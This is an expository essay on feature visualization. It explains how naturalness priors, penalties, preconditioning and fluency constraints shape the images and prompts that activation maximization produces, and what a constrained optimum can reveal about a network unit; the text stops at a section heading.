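# Feature visualization: what comes from the model and what comes from the naturalness prior

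## What feature visualization is and why it needs a constraint

Feature visualization is a family of methods for studying a trained neural network. A researcher picks one part of the network, searches for an input that makes that part respond as strongly as possible, and tries to infer from the result what the part responds to. The input is usually an image, though more recently it has also been text. If the constructed image is full of dog snouts, the part probably has something to do with dog snouts.

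Searching only for an input that produces a strong response usually yields an image that looks like static or text that reads like gibberish. Researchers therefore add a preference for natural-looking images or fluent text, called a naturalness prior, and the result then depends on both the network and the prior. Someone who finds dog snouts in the image needs to know whether they came from the network or the prior. An auditor who reads a constructed prompt as a sign that a language model has some dangerous capability has the same question.

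### Units and activations

Researchers developed feature visualization on image classifiers. These networks take in an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and process it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. In a convolutional network, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same small set of weights at different positions across the image. The last layer gives one score per category, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus".

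Any of these numbers can be the target of the search. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list single neurons, channels, whole layers and class scores as options, and the choice visibly affects the resulting images. A classifier converts its raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so a search that maximizes the probability of "bell pepper" can succeed by lowering every other score. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximizing the raw score. Below, "unit" means whichever part is under study, and $s(x)$ is its activation on the input $x$.

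Single neurons are often poor targets for visualization. One neuron in GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, responded to cats, foxes and cars. The usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so they encode features as overlapping directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate these directions. It takes the vector $h$ of activations at one layer, computes a much longer vector $f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$, and reconstructs $h$ from that. Each component of the longer vector is called a latent, and a sparsity penalty during training keeps most latents inactive on any given input. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) uses SAEs with about 16,000 latents at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Latents are more promising targets than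 neurons because they more often correspond to one recognizable thing.

### From dataset examples to activation maximization

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to run the network over a large collection of images or texts and keep those that activate the unit most. These inputs, called dataset examples, are real rather than constructed, and they can be varied. One can also look at inputs that activate the unit only moderately.

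Dataset examples can still mislead. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch that activates a unit. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the most informative input, and the common practice of inspecting the top nine images can hide that a unit responds to several different kinds of thing. Cardoso and colleagues describe a problem like the bird example in text, where a topic and the language people discuss it in may occur together throughout a corpus.

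Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to search the space of all possible inputs instead, and called this activation maximization:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, s(x)$$

In words, $x^*$ is the input at which the unit's activation is largest. Nobody can try every image, so the search proceeds by gradient ascent. It starts from random pixels. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel got slightly brighter, and then moves all the pixels a little way in the direction of increase:

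$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla s(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The calculus is the same as in training a network, but in feature visualization the weights are fixed and the image changes.

Even this first version had a constraint. Consider a first-layer neuron, before its nonlinearity, with $s(x) = w \cdot x$. Doubling the contrast of the image doubles the activation, so the activation has no maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the overall size of the image, $\|x\| = \rho$. This gives a single solution, $x^* = \rho w / \|w\|$, which is a picture of the neuron's own weights. Deeper units have no such formula, but in small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern, and the patterns looked interpretable.

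This did not hold for large classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues searched for an image with a high "bell pepper" score from CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The search produced speckle that the network classifies as a bell pepper but no human would.

### Where the noise comes from

The speckle consists of high frequencies, meaning values that change sharply from one pixel to the next. It comes partly from the way convolutional networks shrink the image as it moves through the layers, often by sliding a filter along two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of these weights, so the gradient of the summed output is +1 at three pixels of every two-by-two block and −1 at the fourth, whatever the image shows. Gradient ascent adds this grid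 to the image at every step.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced the same problem through ResNet50, a much deeper classifier. High-frequency energy in the gradient jumped wherever the network used max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window. Replacing max-pooling with averaging clearly reduced it. They found a similar trend in an untrained ResNet50, so some of the noise comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it learned. The paper studied heatmaps of which pixels matter to a decision, but these, like feature visualization, rely on the gradient with respect to the input.

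In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tentatively suggest a further cause of the high-frequency patterns. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five with the highest had an average of 5.4. To use both, the next layer needs larger weights on the high-frequency filters, and these weights multiply the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. Two years later, Olah and colleagues wrote that they still did not fully understand the patterns.

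The speckled image does activate the unit, so the noise is not simply wrong. Olah and colleagues connect it with adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" after changes too slight to matter to a person. The unconstrained search looks for the array of pixels that activates the unit most, out of all possible arrays, and nearly all of those look like nothing recognizable. Most researchers want to know about inputs that the network might plausibly receive, which requires a different formula.

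### Penalties, and the range from none to total

The usual formula subtracts a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, [\, s(x) - \lambda R(x) \,]$$

$R(x)$ is large when $x$ looks unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation the search will give up for naturalness. With $\lambda = 0$, the noise comes back. Nguyen and colleagues also interpret the penalty as a prior over which images are likely. A simple $R$ adds up the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme brightness. Another is total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* (2025) still uses both to visualize the SAE latents of a vision network.

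Olah and colleagues arrange the possible constraints along a range that starts with no constraint, which produces an adversarial example. Frequency penalties come next, such as total variation or a slight blur at every step. They suppress the speckle directly, but they also suppress genuine edges and fine textures, so the image for a unit that responds to fine texture may not show that it does.

Transformation robustness is a somewhat stronger constraint. Before each step, the program randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image (by up to 16 pixels, 5 degrees and 5 percent in the settings Olah and colleagues report), so a pattern that works only in exact alignment with the pixel grid gains little. Learned priors are stronger still. A common one is a generator, a network that has learned from real images to turn a short code into a picture. The search varies the code instead of the pixels,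 so it can only reach pictures the generator can produce. These visualizations look the most like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that they can make it hard to tell the network's contribution from the prior's. The strongest constraint is to use dataset examples, which allows only inputs that already exist.

On this account, stronger constraints produce pictures that are more connected to real use but also more likely to include misleading correlations. In the example of the bird on its branch, a search through photographs will keep returning branches along with the birds, and a generator trained on the same photographs may well produce both too.

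Newer work has widened the range of constraints but still depends on them. *VITAL* (2025) replaces simple smoothness penalties with a requirement that the image's features be distributed like those of real images. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the 2017 toolkit to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Even with penalties, the search collapsed into high-frequency noise on every unit they used for calibration unless it began from a suitable picture. They made the starting picture by having Stable Diffusion generate an image with the target unit's activation artificially increased.

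In one of their cases, the prior visibly outweighed the feature being visualized. An SAE latent gave clear human figures at two of the three stages of generation they examined, with an activation of 6.7 at the better one. At the third stage the activation reached only 1.8, and the result was a plain image resembling the starting picture. They also found that an image can be unreadable even when the search succeeds. A raw channel whose dataset examples were all animals reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but the picture was still a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers. Many SAE latents from the same layer gave recognizable subjects, so the problem was at least partly the choice of unit.

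Human taste also enters, less obviously, when someone chooses $\lambda$. Szokalski and Modrzejewski changed a setting whenever the change made the images look better to them, and Yosinski and colleagues picked four combinations of settings after reviewing the output of 300. That is reasonable if the aim is a legible picture. But it means the images are legible partly because the researchers selected for legibility, so their legibility is weak evidence that the network's own features are legible.

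### Changing the destination or changing the route

Some techniques smooth the gradient and leave the image and the objective alone. Olah and colleagues call this preconditioning and argue that it differs in kind from regularization. A regularizer, such as the penalty $R$, changes which image is best, while a preconditioner changes only the path of the search.

The algebra is short. Write the image as $x = Az$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and run gradient ascent on $z$ instead of $x$. The image then moves by

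$$\eta \, A A^{\top} \nabla s(x)$$

at each step. This is zero exactly where $\nabla s(x)$ is zero, so the peaks of the activation are where they always were. With a penalty, by contrast, the search comes to rest where $\nabla s(x) = \lambda \nabla R(x)$, which in general is somewhere else. Olah and colleagues choose an $A$ that describes the image as a sum of waves, scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and that also removes the correlations between colours. Movement towards fine speckle becomes slow and movement towards broad shapes fast.

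A preconditioner leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged, but it can change where the search stops, and that stopping point is the image people see. It therefore has to count as part of the naturalness prior when we ask what came from the network. The activation has many local peaks, and the route the search takes affects which one it climbs. The search may also stop before reaching the top of a peak. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps and saw signs that longer runs would still improve the result, while Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran 100. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether their preconditioner only sped up the search, because it still seemed to reduce the noise with every other constraint switched off.

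### The same method for text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient ascent needs inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixel values can, but there are no intermediate tokens between "dog" and "cat". A search can instead gradually adjust the vectors that the model converts tokens into, but it ends at vectors that match no token, and rounding to the nearest token can lose most of the activation. Testing every prompt is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{56}$ prompts of twelve tokens. Current methods swap whole tokens and use the gradient as a rough guide to which swaps to try.

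Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, explain the gibberish much as one would explain the speckle. Fluent language occupies a tiny part of the space of prompts, and nothing in $s(x)$ favours it. Their remedy is a penalty on cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it is

$$R(x) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

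where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Twelve-token excerpts from the Pile, a large text collection, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so a perplexity of about 40 is ordinary for such short texts and 121 is one standard deviation above the mean.

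Nothing in this fluency constraint corresponds to the blur or the small rotation. It is a learned prior from the outset, which puts it near the strong end of the 2017 range. Thompson and colleagues used one model, Pythia-12B, as the network under study and as the judge of fluency. They note that using a larger model as the judge produces prompts that people find easier to understand, but this gain in readability does not come from the unit. Cardoso and colleagues question whether the constraint belongs here. People who attack language models want fluent prompts partly to get past filters that reject strange text, and a researcher inspecting a latent faces no such filter.

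### One picture and four prompts

How much a visualization reveals about the network depends on the prior. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) searched for images that a classifier would label as dumbbells. The resulting images contained dumbbells, each with a muscular arm attached. The prior imposed little more than the statistics of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. It contained nothing about arms, so the arms are good evidence about the classifier, whose training images perhaps never showed a dumbbell without one. If a generator trained on photographs had produced the same picture, the arm would be weaker evidence, because photographs of dumbbells often include arms and the generator could have added one even if the classifier's score did not depend on it.

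For text, take one neuron in the seventeenth layer of Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues found these prompts for it, among others, at different strengths of the fluency constraint:

| Prompt | Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| STV is the best format on TV, the radio and | 30 | 0.13 |
| OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and | 49 | 2.10 |
| Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | 94 | 3.03 |
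| UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA | 3,596 | 3.54 |

The first prompt mentions TV and barely activates the neuron, so the word alone is not enough. The promotional wording of the second and third prompts may matter, but the last prompt has no such wording and activates the neuron most. It contains the names of two American television networks in a string of words that is hardly a sentence. The neuron may respond to advertising copy and also to something else, or "newest hit" and "streaming online" may be there mainly because they make a plausible sentence around whatever it does respond to. The four prompts are compatible with either explanation, though anyone who saw only the third would guess that the neuron responds to advertisements for television programmes.

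## What a constrained optimum can and cannot tell us

The four prompts for the same Pythia-12B neuron differ because the weight on fluency changed. To decide how much of each prompt to attribute to the neuron, a researcher needs to know exactly how that weight affects the search. Elementary probability is enough to work this out for both images and text.

### Reading a penalty as a prior

The search looks for the input with the largest value of $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$. The exponential function always increases, so the same input also has the largest value of

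$$\exp[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,] = \exp[\,s(x)\,] \cdot \exp[\,-\lambda R(x)\,]$$

The first factor depends only on the unit and the second only on the penalty. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the second factor as a prior distribution over images, $p_{\text{reg}}(x) \propto \exp(-\lambda R(x))$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to". The visualization is then the mode, or most probable image, of a distribution that multiplies the two factors. An image can be the mode because it activates the unit strongly, because it has a high prior probability, or through some mixture of the two, and we can't tell from the image alone how much each contributed.

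Each constraint from the previous section corresponds to a specific prior. A penalty on squared pixel values gives a bell curve around a uniform grey image, with variance $1/(2\lambda)$ for each pixel. A generator gives a prior that is zero for every picture it cannot produce. The fluency constraint for text gives the prior $p(x)^{\lambda/n}$, where $p(x)$ is the language model's probability for the whole prompt.

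Some of these priors describe real images very badly. Samples from the bell curve look like television static. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) acknowledged this in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*. They wanted to restrict the search to natural images, arguing that classifiers are "essentially 'unspecified'" on other images and that few people care how they behave there. Nobody had a good model of natural images, so they used simple penalties as a stand-in.

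Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a spoonbill from the activations of one layer, using a total variation penalty that raised the size of each local change to a power. With a power of 1, the reconstruction had sharp isolated spikes. With 1.5 or 2, the spikes disappeared and the picture became blurrier. The activations were the same each time, so these differences came from the penalty. Powers below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better, but Mahendran and Vedaldi note that they make the spikes worse. Apparently, a penalty that describes real images more accurately can still produce a less natural optimum.

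The probabilistic reading goes back at least to *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), which paired an image generator with a replaceable network that controls what it generates. This reading is easy to justify for a classifier. If $s(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, then $\exp[s(x)]$ is that probability, and by Bayes' rule its product with the prior is proportional to the probability of the image given the class. A neuron's activation is not the logarithm of any probability, so Bayes' rule does not justify exponentiating it. Multiplying the prior by $s(x)^2$ instead could give a different "best" image. Zhou and colleagues derive the exponential from another principle.

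### The distribution closest to natural images

Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images. Zhou and colleagues look for a second distribution, $q$, instead of one best image. They require that the average activation over $q$ reach some level $m$, and that $q$ otherwise differ from $p$ as little as possible. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

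where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over images drawn from $q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and large when $q$ often produces images that are rare under $p$. They call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. It is "soft" because only the average has to reach $m$, so individual images can fall short.

The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(\beta s(x))}{Z(\beta)}$$

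where $Z(\beta)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, start from natural images and multiply the probability of each by a factor that grows exponentially with its activation. This is called exponential tilting, and $\beta$ sets how strong the tilt is.

The proof takes a few lines. By the definition of $q_\beta$, $\log[q_\beta(x)/p(x)] = \beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta)$. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives, for any distribution $q$,

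$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] - \log Z(\beta)$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and the second is at least $\beta m$ for any $q$ that meets the requirement. The total is therefore at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$, and only $q_\beta$, with $\beta$ chosen so that its average activation is exactly $m$, reaches this bound. Such a $\beta$ is easy to find because the average activation increases with $\beta$. If natural images already average $m$ or more, $\beta$ is zero and the optimal $q$ is $p$.

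Two images that activate the unit equally keep the relative frequency they had under $p$ after tilting, which matters a lot for telling the unit and the prior apart. Suppose a unit responds equally to every bird and to nothing else, and 70 percent of bird photographs include a branch. Tilting makes birds more common, but 70 percent of the bird images still include a branch. The single most probable image may well show a bird on a branch. In twenty samples with birds, however, about six will have no branch and the same activation, so a viewer can conclude that a branch isn't needed to activate the unit.

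The tilted distribution still contains the branch, but it also contains the variation a reader needs to discount the branch. Zhou and colleagues call a distribution "faithful" if its average activation is high and "interpretable" if it is close to natural images. Images of birds on branches meet both criteria, so a distribution can be faithful in this sense even if parts of the picture don't matter to the unit.

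To sample from $q_\beta$, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator of the same kind as Stable Diffusion. At each noise-removal step, their method estimates the finished picture, computes the gradient of the activation there, and shifts the process in that direction. They prove that an ideal version of the method samples exactly from $q_\beta$, but it needs a correction term that is generally impossible to compute, so they use the gradient at the estimated picture instead. The samples are therefore approximate, and the diffusion model itself only approximates the distribution of natural images.

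### What single optima, top examples and prompts leave out

Zhou and colleagues use the tilted distribution as a standard for judging other methods. They object to single optima because, in high dimensions, the most probable image can be unlike almost everything the distribution produces. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur. Similarly, for a Gaussian distribution over $d$ independent pixels with variance 1, the mode is uniform grey, but samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance is at most $\exp(-9d/64)$, which for a thousand pixels is below $10^{-61}$.

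This is a good reason not to treat an optimized image as an example of the unit's normal input, but it doesn't mean the image misrepresents the unit. A sequence of all heads is very unusual even for a coin biased toward heads, yet it correctly indicates the direction of the bias.

The second target is dataset search, in which a researcher keeps only images above some activation. Among distributions confined to those images, the closest to the natural image distribution $p$ is $p$ with everything below the cutoff removed. If we choose $\beta$ so that the tilted distribution has the same average activation as this cutoff distribution, the tilted one must be at least as close to $p$, because the cutoff distribution was also a candidate in the soft problem.

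Zhou and colleagues compared the cutoff and tilted distributions in a toy world with two-dimensional "images" and an activation between 0 and 8. They measured the distance between distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At an average activation of 7, the cutoff distribution was 0.62 away from the natural one and the tilted distribution was 0.51 away. The cutoff distribution was also less stable, moving by 0.035 when the required average rose by 0.08, compared with 0.019 for the tilted one.

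They also prove that the KL divergence between two cutoff distributions can be infinite even when the cutoffs are almost the same. KL becomes infinite whenever the first distribution includes images that the second excludes, however few there are. On the 0-to-1 scale, though, a small change in the cutoff has a small effect. If activations follow a standard bell curve and the cutoff is at their average, a slight rise in the required activation moves the cutoff distribution about three times as far as the tilted one. This ratio grows as the cutoff rises, but it is finite at every cutoff.

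They also object that a cutoff mostly selects images that barely pass it. This seems less serious when we keep the top nine of a million photographs, as is usual, since the ninth-best image already activates the unit about as strongly as any photograph does. The bigger problem is that all nine are extreme cases, as Zhou and colleagues also argue. The tilt suggests a remedy that takes little computation, which is to draw dataset examples at random with weights $\exp(\beta s(x))$ for a moderate $\beta$. With a very large $\beta$, the weights again select only the top image.

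Their last criticism concerns methods that search over prompts for an image generator. DiffExplainer adjusts the vectors that the generator receives in place of words, and DEXTER searches over actual words, in both cases until the generated pictures have the desired effect. Let $p$ now be the generator's own distribution of images. The identity from the proof above implies that any $q$ with the required average activation satisfies

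$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$$

If no prompt produces $q_\beta$, the method has to move further from natural images than the activation requires, and the last term is a lower bound on the excess. This excess could be large for, say, a unit that responds to a weave that has no name.

The inequality holds for any restricted family of distributions, though, including one that comes very close to $q_\beta$, so it can't establish how much prompts lose in practice. Zhou and colleagues rely on experiments with the vision network DINOv3 for that.

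The tilted distribution is also limited because it depends on $p$. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may still favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that influences the network.

### A linear example

An invented example with two features makes the prior's contribution visible in numbers. Let $x = (x_1, x_2)$ record how much of each feature an image contains, relative to the average. The unit is linear, $s(x) = w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, so the weights $w$ describe it completely. Natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each feature and the extent to which they vary together. Apart from a constant, $\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} x^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} x$. The optimum of $\beta s(x) + \log p(x)$ is where the gradient is zero:

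$$\beta w - \Sigma^{-1} x = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^* = \beta \Sigma w$$

The unit's weights are $w$, but the picture shows $\Sigma w$. The two can look quite different:

| Unit's weights $w$ | Natural images | Picture $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | variances 1 and 1, correlation 0.8 | $\beta$(1, 0.8) |
| (1, 1) | variances 9 and 1, no correlation | $\beta$(9, 1) |
| (1, −0.8) | variances 1 and 1, correlation 0.8 | $\beta$(0.36, 0) |

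The features in the first row could be birds and branches. The unit has no weight on branches, but the picture has nearly as much branch as bird because the two tend to appear together in natural images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the same failure with cows. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a realistic visualization of a unit that responds only to grass may show cows on grass.

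In the second row, the features might be broad shapes and fine texture. The unit gives them equal weight, but the picture has nine times as much shape as texture because natural images vary much more in shape. A reader could easily miss the texture. In the third row, the unit subtracts 0.8 times the second feature from the first, but the picture contains no trace of the second feature.

$\Sigma w$ correctly shows which features tend to be present when the unit is active, since it is the covariance between each feature and the unit's activation. The weights instead show what the unit computes. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they train a linear decoder on brain recordings, and some deliberately choose the covariance. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a formula from Haufe and colleagues that multiplies the decoder's weights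 by the covariance of the recorded signals, much as the Gaussian prior does here. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder often puts weight on a source that carries no relevant signal, to cancel noise that the source shares with another. A map of raw weights would then highlight the wrong part of the brain. But someone studying a neural network often wants to know about that kind of cancellation, and the picture in the third row doesn't show it.

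The example also bears on the complaint about single optima. For a Gaussian prior and a linear unit, the tilted distribution is a Gaussian with mean $\beta \Sigma w$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The optimum is this mean, and in that sense a fair summary of the distribution. Drawing samples doesn't remove the branch from the first row. But the samples vary, so a researcher who records the unit's activation on each one can see that the amount of branch doesn't affect the activation among samples with the same amount of bird.

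The same calculation covers preconditioning, which moves the image by $\eta A A^{\top} \nabla s(x)$ at each step. For a linear unit the gradient is always $w$, so after $T$ steps from a grey image the picture is $T\eta\, A A^{\top} w$. A Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma = A A^{\top}$ and strength $\beta = T\eta$ would give the same picture. A linear unit's activation has no maximum, so the picture depends on the path the search takes and when it stops.

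### Dividing the prior out

If a researcher knows $\Sigma$, and it has an inverse, the weights can be recovered from the picture:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \Sigma^{-1} x^*$$

Applying this to the first row of the table turns (1, 0.8) back into (1, 0). A researcher who wrote down the Gaussian penalty knows $\Sigma$.

However, dividing by the covariance amplifies errors in directions where natural images vary little. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, their difference is one such direction, and the division magnifies an error in it fivefold. At a correlation of 0.99, it magnifies the error a hundredfold. In real images, the low-variance directions are mostly fine detail, so the division boosts the high frequencies that the prior was meant to suppress.

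At a correlation of exactly 1, the method cannot distinguish units with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), because the two features always occur in equal amounts and all three units produce the picture $\beta$(1, 1). In general, if $v$ is a direction in which the prior allows no variation, then $\Sigma v = 0$ and $\Sigma(w + v) = \Sigma w$, so adding any amount of $v$ to the weights leaves the picture unchanged. Units whose weights differ only in this way have the same activation on every input that the prior allows, so taking more samples from the prior cannot distinguish them, and neither can any other observation confined to those inputs. For example, if a generator always draws a branch under a bird, its pictures cannot show whether a unit responds to the bird, the branch or both. Finding out requires inputs that the prior rules out. Whether these are worth trying depends on whether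 the network will ever receive a bird without a branch.

Neither a deep unit nor a diffusion model comes with a single matrix to divide by. What survives is a condition on gradients. At any smooth optimum of $\beta s(x) + \log p(x)$,

$$\beta \nabla s(x^*) = -\nabla \log p(x^*)$$

so the pull of the unit and the pull of the prior cancel. The researcher has the network and can compute $\nabla s(x^*)$ directly. For a linear unit that is $w$, and there is no need to divide anything. For a deep unit it gives the effect of slightly changing each pixel of this one image, complete with the high-frequency noise from the previous section. Knowing how the activation changes when part of the branch gets a little brighter is not the same as knowing what would happen without the branch.

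### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Linearity made the example easy, and nobody knows that much about a unit deep inside a network. Geirhos and colleagues ask what an optimum can guarantee under weaker assumptions. They scale every input to lie in the box $[0,1]^d$ and every activation to lie between 0 and 1. Writing $f$ for the unit's activation as a function of its input, they define a feature visualization as

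$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

Suppose we know exactly which inputs have the lowest and highest activation $f(x)$, and what those two activations are. A real search only approximates these. A decoder $D$ is any rule, applied by a person or a program, that uses these four items to predict $f(x)$ for every input $x$. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and true values over all inputs.

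A decoder that ignores the images and always outputs the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder $D$ and every $f$ in a class such as neural networks, the class contains another function $f'$ with the same visualization, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, on which the decoder's error is at least half the range.

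Two functions of one variable are enough for the proof. Both have their minimum, 0, at $x = 0$ and their maximum, 1, at $x = 1$. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and then stays there. Their visualizations are the same, so a decoder has to make the same prediction for both. At $x = 0.5$ one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The flat stretches create ties for the minimum and maximum, but a very slight slope would break them and barely change the result.) The same pair shows that a decoder can't even reliably tell whether an input's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

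Neither function is exotic. The first is what a single neuron with the most common nonlinearity computes. Geirhos and colleagues go through ten classes of function, from no assumptions to very strong ones:

| What the user knows about $f$ | Can the user predict $f(x)$, exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (black box) | No | No |
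| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
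| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no decoder has a guarantee, though partial success is possible in a few of these rows. For convex functions, the theorem's unavoidable error drops from half the range to a quarter. A limit on the slope helps when it is so tight that the function must go almost straight from its minimum to its maximum.

The row for linear functions with several inputs differs from the previous example, where dividing by $\Sigma$ recovered the weights, because the inputs are confined to a box. A linear function on a box has its maximum at a corner, and the corner reveals the sign of each weight but not its size. For example, $0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1$ and $0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$ both have their maximum, 1, at (1, 0) and their minimum, 0, at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues remark that without the box, or with regularization,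 the optimum of a linear function can be enough to recover it. So if the researcher knows the exact form of a penalty, adding it can make the result more informative about the unit than plain activation maximization.

### How far the theorems reach

These worst-case results establish that a misleading function $f'$ exists, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are too simple to dismiss as functions that training would never find. They also say that estimating how common such functions are would require a much better theory of what networks learn. The table's result for trained networks doesn't provide that theory. Its proof constructs, for each function, a dataset on which that function is the best possible predictor, and the data need not resemble photographs.

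In some experiments, people predict units from visualizations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorems, since a person's way of interpreting pictures can happen to suit the units in the experiment. They add that such a person would have to do worse than chance on some other units. Even if that is true, those units may be rare or absent in trained networks. The theorems rule out a guarantee for all functions, but a method could still work on most of the units people look at.

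Requiring a small error at every input is also strict, since a decoder fails if it is badly wrong on one strange image. In the two-function example, though, the functions differ by half the range even on average, so the failure there is not limited to one input.

A bigger restriction is that the user sees only the extremes. One measurement at $x = 0.5$ would distinguish the two functions. Geirhos and colleagues expect their results to extend to sets of top dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently near those peaks. That seems right for a handful of peaks. They add the condition that the method must not narrow down the possible functions too much. A spread of inputs with weak, moderate and strong activations narrows them down considerably more than the peaks do.

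They also looked for evidence of the theory in a real network. If simple functions are easier to recover, visualizations should work better for units that behave more linearly. For 84 units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), they measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps of the search and compared it with existing scores for how well people interpret the units. Units whose gradients turned less at the start scored better, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. But the effect faded over longer stretches of the search, and a second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had no relation to the scores (0.02). They call this result preliminary, which seems fair because it depends so much on the choice of measure.

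An optimum does guarantee one thing without any assumption about the unit. If $x^*$ really has the highest value of $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, then every other input satisfies

$$s(x) \;\le\; s(x^*) + \lambda\,[\,R(x) - R(x^*)\,]$$

No input that the penalty rates at least as natural as $x^*$ activates the unit more strongly than $x^*$ does. However, the unit may respond just as strongly to many inputs that look nothing like $x^*$.

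The ceiling also depends on the search finding the true optimum. For the Pythia-12B neuron, the search found a prompt about the "newest hit on TV" with perplexity 49 and activation 2.10. If that prompt were the true optimum for its fluency penalty, no prompt of the same length with a perplexity of 49 or less could activate the neuron above 2.10. But the search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a fluent prompt on a different subject could activate it more.

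## Vision experiments that change the prior and keep the network

A researcher can't tell from a single picture how much of it came from the unit, but can make several pictures of the same unit under different priors and compare them. Content that appears under only one prior probably comes partly from that prior. Image researchers have made many such comparisons over the past decade, usually to show that a new prior gives better pictures, so they measured picture quality more often than they measured what had changed.

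### One bell pepper or many pieces

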